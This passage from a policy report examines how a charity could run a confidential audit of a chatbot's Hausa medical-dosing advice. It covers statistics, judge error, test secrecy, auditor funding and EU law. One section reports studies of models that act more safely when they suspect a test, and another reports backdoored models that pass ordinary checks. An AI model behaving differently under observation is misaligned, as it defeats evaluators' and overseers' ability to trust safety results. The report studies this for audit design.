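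A provider might also substitute another model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. If a share $\varepsilon$ of requests goes to another model, all $m$ checks reach the claimed model with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $\varepsilon = 2\%$ and 100 checks, this probability is about 13%. Even a check that reaches the other model may get an ordinary-looking answer. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore scores each answer by how surprising it would be from the claimed model, and counts the answers that stay surprising under different settings. Its tests covered 143,955 answers, but the claimed models had public weights.

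The developer may also recognise the auditor and switch models during the audit. *Trust from afar*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested ways of detecting altered versions of GPT-2. Detection depended mainly on the choice of questions. One cheating system could pass a test made of repeated tokens, but a single more varied test exposed it. A model with a hidden trigger passed every ordinary test and failed only when the questions targeted the trigger. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out such switching, and proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof to each response.

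Attestation prevents such a switch inside the enclave, but the comparison with the public chatbot happens outside it. The charity should make that comparison through ordinary customer accounts, over several weeks, with questions that don't resemble an audit.

### Products contain more than weights

*The name is not the model* reports a June 2026 test that sent the same 100 harmful requests to one of Google's Gemini models by two routes: Google's own API and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Eleven AI graders judged 57% of the OpenRouter answers harmful, compared with 12% of Google's. A later comparison found a large gap even between two routes that reported the same dated version of the model. On one route, the share of requests the model accepted fell from 57% to 19% in twelve days, with no change in the version label.

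This was one person's test of one model, with instructions that pushed it to comply, so the test shows that such gaps can occur but not how common they are. The author could not tell what caused them. The two routes may have used the same weights with different hidden instructions or filters, in which case a hash of the weights would be the same for both.

The chatbot on a parent's phone probably has several such additions. Its developer may give it standing instructions, filter its answers, let it remember earlier conversations and connect it to web search. Search could improve the advice by finding an official dosing guide, or make it worse by finding a mistaken forum post. The enclave test wouldn't cover any of this unless the developer put the whole product inside, which would be difficult for live search. As a partial check, the charity could write separate prompts that it doesn't mind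 exposing and run them in both the enclave and the app.

The product will also change after the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings include their assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. The charity's report should record the date, the hash of the weights, the standing instructions, the filters and whether search was on, and list which changes would require a new test.

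### Do the prompts measure the harm?

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the thing it claims to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

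At least 27% of the benchmarks in the review relied partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material was easy to get. For instance, if a benchmark reuses a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles harder ones. The review stops at 2024, and only 8.1% of its benchmarks were about alignment, so we can't judge today's safety tests from its percentages. But the charity could easily make the same mistake, because its pharmacists will tend to write about errors they have seen in their own pharmacies, while parents may be asking about herbal remedies or sending photographs of labels.

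A 5% failure rate on the prompts is therefore not a 5% failure rate in real conversations. Suppose 300 prompts are about fever syrup and 300 are about combining medicines, and the chatbot fails 3 of the first group and 27 of the second. If 90% of parents' actual questions are about fever syrup, the rate they experience is closer to

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 9\% = 1.8\%.$$

The charity would need evidence of what parents ask to choose these weights, perhaps from a helpline's records.

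*TukaBench* (2026) covers Hausa and six other African languages. Like the African Trust and Safety benchmark, it leaves out easy cases. It excludes prompts that GPT-5.2 trivially refused, so its scores can't be read as everyday rates of harm either.

The wording of the prompts matters as well as their topics. Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of 27 safety benchmarks made no allowance for dialect or for mixing languages. Their marks depend partly on judgement. When the second author independently marked 12 benchmarks, the two reviewers gave the same mark only 51% of the time. Even so, the charity should include prompts in regional varieties of Hausa and the mixture of Hausa and English that some parents type.

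The score also doesn't measure how often dangerous answers lead to children being injured. Some parents will check the dose on the bottle or ask a nurse, and others will follow the chatbot's advice. The charity would need clinic records or interviews with parents to estimate how often harm occurs.

### How much could chance explain?

Even if the prompts were a perfect random sample of parents' questions, another 600 would probably give a slightly different score. For a measured rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ prompts, one standard 95% interval is

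$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.05$ and $n = 600$, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 7%, so a rival chatbot that scored 6% might be no more dangerous.

Results for smaller groups of prompts are much less certain. If 60 of the prompts are about babies and the chatbot fails three of them, the failure rate is again 5%, but the interval is roughly 2 to 14%. Similar prompts also provide less information than independent ones. If the pharmacists wrote ten versions each of 60 questions, and answers to versions of the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the 600 prompts would provide only as much information as about 162 independent ones. The overall interval would widen to about 2.6 to 9.5%.

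A perfect score leaves some doubt too. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, the chatbot would still get through all 600 prompts without a dangerous answer about 5% of the time. A 0.5% failure rate would produce about 5,000 dangerous answers to a million similar questions. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the charity would need to see no failures in nearly 3,000 prompts.

Chatbots also vary from one run to the next. In the Gemini test, OpenRouter's model accepted 57 of 100 requests on each of two days, but its decision changed on 36 of them. A developer that fixed only the failures from one run would therefore miss others. The charity should ask each question several times if it can, and publish the interval with the score. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

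### Is the judging right?

If a second AI model marks the answers inside the enclave, its mistakes also affect the score. Suppose this judge catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On average, its verdicts would be:

| | Flagged as dangerous | Passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dangerous answers | 27 | 3 |
| 570 safe answers | 28.5 | 541.5 |

The judge flags 55.5 answers out of 600, or 9.25%, although the true rate is 5%. More than half of the flagged answers are safe. The charity can correct the total in the same way as for the complaint log. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the correction in terms of rates:

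$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.0925 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.05,$$

where $\theta$ is the true rate, $p$ is the reported rate, $q_1$ is the share of dangerous answers that the judge catches, and $q_0$ is the share of safe answers that it passes. To use it, the charity has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set, a group of answers that people have marked as well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to include the uncertainty in those estimates. If the judge is weak, the denominator approaches zero and the correction becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns.

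A small calibration set can make the correction useless even if the judge is good. Suppose the pharmacists mark 100 answers as safe and the judge wrongly flags five of them. The judge's real false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 11%, and the corrected rate could be from zero to 8%, depending on which value the charity uses. For a test of this size, the pharmacists would do better to reread all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest, or to mark all 600 themselves.

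#### Judges in less-resourced languages

In the joint test by government institutes, Vij and colleagues compared an AI judge with human markers in ten languages. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and no more than 5% in Kiswahili, so the amount of text available in a language does not fully explain the problem. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but still gave harmful information. This mistake is worrying in a medical test, because a chatbot can easily write "consult a doctor" before giving the wrong dose.

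Nobody seems to have measured this for Hausa in the main research literature. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers on multilingual or less-resourced settings, and the only sub-Saharan languages they cover are Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba. Eight of the papers never compared the judge's verdicts with human marks or known correct answers, and three of those eight used the judge on less-resourced languages. One study in the survey found that the consistency of judges' verdicts across 25 languages was about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

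Results from India are better. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports agreement of 0.64, on a similar scale, between GPT-4o and people who marked a sample of 3,000 answers. When the judge in *IndicSafeEval* (2026) only had to choose between safe and unsafe, its agreement with people was 0.81 to 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. However, that test used jailbreaks, and medical advice may be harder to judge.

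*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The study had six AI judges rate the same answers, and they were more reliable on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI model should not give such advice at all. The study had no human ratings for comparison, so it can't show which judge was right. But if the charity's score could change this much with a different judge, the ministry needs to know which one the charity used and why.

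A later joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two AI judges and human markers. A second judge helps find doubtful cases, but both judges may miss the same wrong dose in Hausa. The pharmacists should therefore still check some of the answers the judges agree on.

### Who checks a secret test?

Canadian reviewers in the joint test could read the prompts, so they noticed that one about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a valid test of copyright violation in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired in 2016. A developer told that its model gives dangerous advice could fairly ask to check the Hausa test for similar mistakes. Secrecy could also protect a careless or biased auditor.

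Publishing the prompts would expose them to contamination and make the next score much harder to interpret. The case for secrecy seems stronger to begin with, provided it covers only the prompts, answers and marking rules, and someone independent can read them.

The charity can publish a commitment to its prompts and marking rules before the audit, so that it can later prove it didn't replace easy questions with hard ones after seeing the answers. If it commits to each prompt separately, adding a secret random number so that nobody can confirm a guess, it can reveal one disputed prompt without revealing the others. A commitment doesn't show that the questions are good, because any text can be hashed.

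The charity still depends on the outside pharmacist to check the quality of the prompts by reading a sample, which should be chosen at random. If a tenth of the 600 prompts are faulty, a sample of 60 will almost certainly include some of them. If only 12 are faulty, the sample will miss them all about 28% of the time. A sample this size is enough to detect a badly made test, but not to guarantee that every accusation is fair, so the pharmacist should also read every prompt that led to a dangerous answer.

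The charity can publish prompts once it has retired them. The developer and the public could then re-mark the old answers and complain if the test was unfair. The ministry may already have acted on the score by then, so delayed release mainly gives the charity a reason to be careful. The pharmacists have to replace every published prompt, so releasing 100 randomly chosen prompts a year might be a reasonable compromise.

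Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, similar to the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. The proposed body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They want developers to have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but not to influence the conclusions. In a confidential audit the developer can't see the questions, so the outside pharmacist might have to raise objections on its behalf.

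### Which scores reach the public?

On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could test many versions there and choose which results to reveal. Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on the site before it released Llama 4.

The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to find out how much luck could help. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine others in between.

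Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had models on the site. Their experiment is still convincing, because any difference in score between identical copies must come from chance.

Confidential audits make this problem harder to detect. Singh and colleagues discovered the private versions by collecting comparisons from the public site, but an enclave that releases only one number gives outsiders no such data. Attestation can prove that a test took place, but not that it was the only one. A developer could pay for ten private audits and publish the best, or publish a good result in Hausa and withhold a bad one in Yoruba.

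The researchers' main remedy is to publish every score, with no option to withdraw one. They also want a public limit on how many versions a developer can test privately, for example three at a time. An audit could apply the same idea by recording the hashes of the model and the benchmark in a public log before each official run, so that anyone could see if a result was missing. Developers could still practise in private on other prompts.

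The charity could be selective too. If it tested five chatbots that were all dangerous 5% of the time and publicised only the worst result, the published score would average about 6%. Before testing begins, the charity should commit to publishing all five results.

### Models that recognise tests

An enclave can stop the developer from recognising the test, but the model still reads the prompts and could recognise it from them. Apollo Research's experiment with o3 showed that suspicion of a test can change how a model behaves.

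Further evidence is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24% of the time when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and 39% of the time otherwise. Two other open-weight models showed a difference in the same direction. The difference may be partly because the most obviously dangerous tasks make a model both more suspicious and more careful. The effect was also not systematic. In one case, a model wrote that refusing might be the correct response to the test, and then carried out the task.

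*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites signs that the model suspected it was being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one test of Claude Opus 4.7. It argues that testers who know a model behaves differently under test should limit their safety claims accordingly, whatever the cause. A low figure may not be reassuring, because there is no single way to measure this suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six approaches on open models and found that their results were barely related. It recommends rewriting test prompts to look like ordinary use.

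The charity could write 200 of its questions in two forms, as an exam question and as a hurried message from a parent. If the chatbot gave 6 dangerous answers to the exam versions and 18 to the messages, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. It might be due to the spelling in the messages rather than the chatbot recognising the exam questions as a test. Either way, the ministry should rely on the higher figure, because parents send messages like those.

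## Why would developers and local organisations take part?

The charity can't run its hidden test without the developer, because only the developer can load the weights into an enclave. A developer that expects a bad score may refuse. Bucknall and colleagues observe that outside evaluations depend on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline without penalty. The charity therefore has to offer the developer something in return. It also has to decide whether the audit is a good use of its pharmacists' time.

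### What a developer gains and risks

A developer can already write its own Hausa test for its chatbot and announce that 95% of the answers were safe, but a health ministry would have little reason to believe it. A score that an outsider obtains through the ordinary API is more credible, though people may still wonder whether the prompts leaked. Trask and colleagues argue that this doubt deprives developers of the strong endorsement a double-blind test could give them. A credible score might help a developer win a contract with the ministry, or a deal with a phone company that wants to offer the chatbot to its customers.

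The audit may also reveal a fault while it is still cheap to fix. Brundage and colleagues mention tests by the UK and US governments' AI institutes that found safety problems, which developers dealt with before release. A developer would much rather learn of thirty wrong doses from a confidential report than have newspapers report that one child was poisoned. Brundage and colleagues also cite China's 2008 milk scandal, after which people distrusted the whole industry, not just the guilty companies. Developers therefore share an interest in audits, but each would prefer its rivals to pay for them.

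Protecting the weights benefits a developer only if it would otherwise have to hand them over. Compared with an API test, putting the weights in an enclave in someone else's data centre adds a new risk, which a developer would accept mainly to accommodate a tester who refuses to use the API.

However, a developer that volunteers may get worse publicity than one that refuses. If it publishes a 5% rate of dangerous answers, journalists can report that figure, while a rival with a 10% rate has published nothing.

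An injured family's lawyers could also use the report against the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit can help a company show it took reasonable care, but this probably works only if the company then fixes the problems the audit finds. A developer that knew about thirty wrong doses and left the chatbot unchanged might well be in a weaker legal position than one that had never had an audit. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers may keep training data secret partly for a similar reason, to defend against copyright claims.

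The developer's engineers and lawyers would also have to do the kind of code review and contract work that slowed the Gemini pilot. And the developer may worry that agreeing to a test in Hausa would make it awkward to refuse groups that work in Yoruba, Igbo or Amharic.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement but not replace a developer's internal safety work, and that assessors should get only the minimum information they need. In its view, outsiders can confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods, or add expertise that the developer lacks. Hausa-speaking pharmacists would most easily find work as added experts, but such experts usually design tests for the developer's internal use, so the ministry might never see the results. The Forum is concerned with severe dangers such as biological weapons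 and does not discuss local harms.

Brundage and colleagues, who set out AVERI's case, want every leading developer to undergo audits. They argue that if only a few volunteer, responsible companies bear the cost and the public remains exposed to the careless ones. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. The Forum represents the companies that auditors would test, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or sell insurance against their failures.

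### Would silence give a bad developer away?

Economic theory gives developers a reason to publish their scores even if nobody makes them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that if sellers can prove how good their products are, buyers should treat silence as a bad sign.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, sell chatbots at the same price. In Hausa, A's chatbot gives dangerous advice 2% of the time, B's 5% and C's 10%. Each developer knows its own rate and can prove it for free. Buyers know the three rates, but not which developer has which.

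1. If all three stay silent, buyers expect the average from each of them, which is about 5.7%.
2. This makes A look worse than it is, so A publishes its 2%.
3. Buyers now expect 7.5% from each of the other two, the average of 5 and 10%. B looks worse than it is, so it publishes as well.
4. Only C is left, and buyers know that its rate is 10% without seeing its score.

This process is called unravelling. Once it has run its course, C loses nothing by publishing.

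The argument works only if developers can prove their rates, because otherwise C could also announce a rate of 2%. Brundage and colleagues warn of this problem in AI, where careful developers pay for safety and careless ones make similar claims while spending less. A sound confidential audit would stop C from passing off A's score as its own. But unravelling also requires cheap audits, and buyers who notice when a developer is silent and know that it has a result to hide.

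#### When audits cost money

Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the cheapest level of company audit starts at \$300,000. Let $v$ be the extra profit in dollars that a developer makes when buyers lower their estimate of its harm rate by one percentage point. A will pay for an audit if

$$(5.67 - 2)\,v > 300{,}000,$$

and B, once A has published, will pay if

$$(7.5 - 5)\,v > 300{,}000.$$

A therefore publishes only if each point is worth at least about \$82,000, and B only if it is worth at least \$120,000. If a point is worth \$100,000, A publishes and B doesn't. Buyers then expect 7.5% from both B and C, so C's chatbot, the most dangerous, looks safer than it is, and B's looks more dangerous than it is.

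If a point is worth only \$15,000, A would gain \$55,000 from an audit that costs \$300,000, so nobody publishes anything. A narrower test costing \$50,000 would be worthwhile for A but not for B, which would gain only \$37,500.

#### When developers can hide results

Developers may also run audits and suppress the results. Imagine six developers, of which three have never had an audit. The other three have private results of 2, 5 and 10%. Buyers can't tell who has been tested, and would expect 5.67% from an untested developer. The developers with 2 and 5% publish. The one with 10% stays silent along with the three untested ones, so buyers expect from each of the four

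$$\frac{3 \times 5.67 + 10}{4} \approx 6.75\%.$$

If the developer with the worst results does not publish them, outsiders cannot tell whether it is hiding them or never ran an audit. A public log that records every audit before it starts would show which developers had started one, but it would not help against a developer that never does.

#### When buyers don't notice

Many buyers will not draw any conclusion from a missing score. Suppose audits are free and A and B have published, but four buyers in five still expect 5.67% from C, while the rest expect 10%. The average expectation is then $0.8 \times 5.67 + 0.2 \times 10 \approx 6.5\%$, so C does better by not publishing. If buyers assume that any famous chatbot is about as safe as the best one, even A gains nothing from publishing.

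Parents who use a free chatbot will probably never look for an audit, but a ministry or a hospital might. The charity can make a missing audit easier to notice by publishing a table of every developer it invited, with "declined" in place of a score for those that did not take part. The table would cost almost nothing to publish and may influence a ministry that is choosing between suppliers.

### Why small markets are the hard case

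A market with many users can still be small in this sense, because its size depends on how much money a safer reputation brings in. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief from the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites figures that rank India and Brazil second and third in ChatGPT use, after the United States. Yet Dias finds that market incentives have not been enough to create a strong auditing sector in developing countries. The brief draws on interviews with 20 people who test or audit AI in Asia, Africa and Latin America. One said that the companies doing this work mostly have foreign clients, and do it because of rules in richer places, such as the European Union's AI Act.

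Dias thinks demand is probably weak because there are few local developers who might pay for voluntary audits. For a language like Hausa, the developer is usually abroad and may have no office in the country, so the ministry has little to bargain with except its own purchases.

Governments in these countries also have less money to do the work themselves. Dias reports initial trust and safety allocations of about \$2 million in India and \$7 million in Brazil. In 2025 the US AI safety institute received \$82 million and its UK counterpart \$65 million. A government that made audits compulsory might face retaliation. The EU's rules have provoked threats of tariffs, and Dias notes that most developing economies are less able to withstand such pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid.

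The cost of computing is a weaker explanation, at least for a test like the charity's, where the pharmacists are the expensive part. As an example of high costs, Dias cites HELM, a Stanford project that spent \$38,001 on API access to closed models. But HELM used about 12 billion tokens across 30 models, while the 600 Hausa prompts and their answers would need about 180,000 tokens for one model.

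Small markets could do better by acting together. If ten countries in which a point is worth \$15,000 agreed to accept the same audit, a point would be worth \$150,000 in total, enough for both A and B to pay \$300,000. The audit would cost more if each country needed its own prompts, but the contract, the code review and the enclave would serve all of them. Nigeria and Niger could start with a Hausa audit, since they could also share much of the test.

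### What a local organisation gains and risks

For the charity, the main attractions are influence and a test it can reuse. If each prompt takes half an hour to write and check, 600 prompts take 300 hours. If the test stays hidden through five audits, that work averages 60 hours per audit, rather than the 300 needed if each test is spoiled after one use, excluding marking. The developer may also fix faults that it would have ignored in an ordinary letter of complaint.

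Past experience is not encouraging. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, complain that technology companies consult outside experts only sporadically and often as an afterthought. They cite Trust & Safety Foundation research that found a lack of trust caused by infrequent contact, poor communication and too little follow-through. They want companies to publish detailed results from their own evaluations and to tell communities what they have improved. The paper is advocacy and gives no figures on how often companies behave badly, but its remedies are reasonable and cheap.

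The charity also risks lending its name to a weak audit. The Gemini pilot produced no public scores, so a charity in the same position could appear in a company's press release but have no results it could report to the ministry. Before signing, the charity should have three promises in writing: it may publish the total even if the result is bad, the developer will not use its name without the charity's approval, and the developer will reply by a fixed date with a list of what it will change.

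The charity could base its contract on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models. Brundage and colleagues say that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and prohibits payment that depends on the result. The Forum's founding members are all in the United States and the United Kingdom, although one, CIP, helped run the Samiksha project in India.

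An evaluator can gradually become dependent on a developer because it needs the developer's cooperation to test the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may put implicit pressure on the evaluator to soften its conclusions. The risk is greater for a charity if the developer's fee also pays two of its five staff.

The charity has some bargaining power. It can put its 100 practice prompts to the public chatbot and publish the result without the developer's agreement. If five answers are dangerous, the true rate for similar questions could be from about 2% to 11%. The developer might therefore welcome a larger confidential test, particularly if it thinks the true rate is near the bottom of that range.

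### Who should pay, and who should choose the auditor?

The source of the money matters most when the payer also chooses the auditor. The main options compare as follows.

| Who pays | Who would usually choose the auditor | Main threat to independence | Suitability for local harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | the developer | the auditor wants to be hired again | poor in small markets, where the developer gains little |
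| A pooled fund | the fund's board | large contributors may dominate the board | good, if local organisations have seats |
| A public body | a ministry or regulator | political pressure | good, if the government has money and experts |
| A buyer | the buyer | after the purchase, the buyer may prefer good news | good for harms to the buyer's own customers |
| An insurer | the insurer | it may ignore harms that never lead to claims | poor where injured people can't sue |

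#### Developers

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues insist that the fee must not depend on the result, but consider this insufficient because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. They cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors who rely on a few large clients. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that no client should provide more than 10 or 15% of an auditor's fees, which requires at least ten or seven clients respectively. Brundage and colleagues doubt that specialist AI auditors could meet either limit, because there are so few leading developers.

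#### Insurers

They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. However, two of the paper's contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that also donates to AVERI. Brundage told Fortune that the insurer had donated because it sees audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it writes. The argument is sound for a company whose customers can claim for their losses, but it is much weaker for the Hausa case, because a wrong dose costs the insurer nothing if a parent in Kano can't realistically sue an American developer.

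#### Buyers and public bodies

A hospital or phone company has good reason to want an accurate score before it signs a contract. After signing, it may be embarrassed by bad news about a product it has already recommended. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when buying AI services for high-stakes uses such as health. This seems the most promising route in a small market because it gives a ministry some power without a new law.

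A public body is independent of the developer but still subject to political pressure. It might avoid testing a chatbot that the government has just promoted, or count criticism of the government as a harm. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts.

#### Pooled funds

A pooled fund can let developers pay for audits without choosing the auditors themselves. If ten developers each paid \$100,000 a year, the fund would have \$1 million, enough for 20 local tests at \$50,000 each. Its board could choose the languages and the auditors, and local organisations could hold enough seats to outvote the developers. This looks like the best arrangement for local harms, because models could still be tested in languages with little commercial value. But developers have no obvious reason to contribute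 unless their customers or a government insist.

Public or charitable money could fill some of the gap. Dias says the United Nations is setting up a Global Fund for AI to give every country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. He recommends that the fund also support auditing. Philanthropy pays for much of the existing work. AVERI had raised \$7.5 million by January 2026, towards a target of \$13 million for two years of operations. Brundage says no donor provides a majority of the money, but the donors include current and former staff of leading AI companies, who may own shares in the companies that auditors would examine.

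There is little evidence about which payment model works best in practice. Brundage and colleagues found few studies of alternatives to direct payment by developers and did not recommend one, although they wanted progress away from direct payment before the end of 2026.

### Protecting people who test in good faith

Some useful tests, such as comparing the public chatbot with the audited model, need to be run without the developer's knowledge. But asking the chatbot about dangerous doses may break the developer's terms of use. The developer could close a charity's accounts or threaten legal action, and a small charity might give up after one letter from a lawyer.

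Security researchers have faced the same problem, and many software companies now promise not to punish people who look for flaws responsibly, a protection known as a safe harbour. Brundage and colleagues propose one for AI that would protect testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. To qualify, testers would have to follow published rules, report faults responsibly, and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. A developer could promise most of this protection in its own terms without waiting for legislation.

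Bhatia and colleagues also ask companies to make such promises. They object that existing programmes for outside researchers let each company choose its own evaluators. A safe harbour would be open to anyone who followed the rules, including a charity the developer had never heard of.

An auditor who has permission may also need protection from lawsuits. A company might sue if a bad report damages its sales or share price, and most auditors have far less money than the developers they test. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will therefore avoid the riskiest systems. They also warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when someone gets hurt. For the Hausa audit, a sensible contract would stop the developer from suing over conclusions reached in good faith, but would not limit a parent's right to sue.

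Hidden prompts make these promises harder to enforce, because the developer can't watch what the testers do inside an enclave. The contract could instead list the permitted subjects and the maximum number of prompts, and the outside pharmacist who reviews the test could confirm that the charity stayed within these limits.

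## Does any law require or allow such audits?

A contract protects the charity only if the developer signs it, and the frontier AI laws of the European Union, California and New York would not force the developer to do so. These laws don't prohibit a confidential audit, and the European rules let a regulator impose something close to one. A law's usefulness to a local organisation depends on whether it requires an outsider to test the model, what access the developer must give, whether local harms count, and whether the organisation may take part.

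### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Developers have to evaluate these models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have to comply with the Act in some other way.

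The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers who sign it to have independent evaluators test a model before release, with two exceptions. Outside testing is not required if the model is no riskier than another that counts as safe, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. While the Code was being drafted, the think tank interface proposed a very similar rule, with a four-week search. It also wanted the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, to accredit evaluators, but the final Code lets developers choose the evaluators themselves, subject to some criteria.

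#### What "appropriate" access means

Under the Code, evaluators must get adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, its token probabilities and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues object that this definition does not specify what access to give in practice, and suggest that the three standards correspond to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3.

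The definition of best practice also favours developers, because it means whatever the developers of such models accept as the best method. If they all think API access is enough, an evaluator will find it hard to argue for deeper access.

The Code is stricter about the secrecy of tests. A developer may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without permission. The rule is weaker for testing after release, when developers must give an adequate number of evaluators free access. Developers may store and analyse the results of these tests to assess systemic risk, but need permission to train on them. Both rules resemble a no-logging contract, since the evaluator can't check whether the developer obeys. The Code mentions attested enclaves as a way to protect the weights from theft, but does not require one to protect the evaluator's prompts.

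Before release, the developer must send the AI Office a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but in a double-blind test the developer has no samples to send. The evaluator could send them instead, as the Code already allows for details of the access that the evaluator received.

The Code also includes a safe harbour for evaluators who test a model after release. If they follow rules on things like user data and public safety, the developer may not retaliate and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. As written, this seems to protect only evaluators the developer has accepted, not every charity that opens an ordinary account.

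#### Would a wrong dose in Hausa count?

Almost certainly not. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as discrimination, hateful or false content, and threats to public mental health. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. Wrong doses fit this definition poorly, because small models also give them and the children in the example live in Nigeria and Niger. If a Maltese health charity raised the same problem, the harm would be inside the EU but still not specific to the most advanced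 models. A model's ability to manipulate an election in Maltese would be a much better candidate.

The Code may be more useful after someone is hurt. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a death must report this to the AI Office within 10 days, or within 15 days for serious harm to health. It must also help users and other outsiders report such incidents. The charity could therefore tell the developer about a poisoned child, though it is unclear whether the reporting duty covers deaths outside the EU.

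#### Could the charity take part?

A local organisation can qualify as an evaluator, but it needs expertise in the systemic risk, experience of testing models, sound information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets it will see. Pharmacists could supply the medical knowledge in a team whose other members know how to test models. The evaluator must also be financially independent of the developer, so a charity that paid two of its five staff from the developer's fee would probably not qualify.

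The charity also cannot easily complain if a developer ignores its duties. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the Commission's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A separate channel for those duties is open only to companies that build products on someone else's model.

#### The Commission's own tests

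The European Commission can also test a model itself, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* has set out how since July 2026. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API, to its weights, or to the computers that host it, up to the level the developer's own employees have. It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the test.

This is the closest the law comes to a confidential audit of an unwilling developer. With only API access, the Commission would still depend on the developer to obey the order about logs, but if it demanded the weights, it could run the test on a machine of its choosing. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose.

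The European Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, usually after an open call. It checks, among other things, whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A local organisation could apply, but what it works on would have to match the purpose of the test. *Article 92*, the Commission's guide to this part of the Act, gives two purposes, which are checking whether a developer has met its duties when other information is insufficient and investigating systemic risks in the EU.

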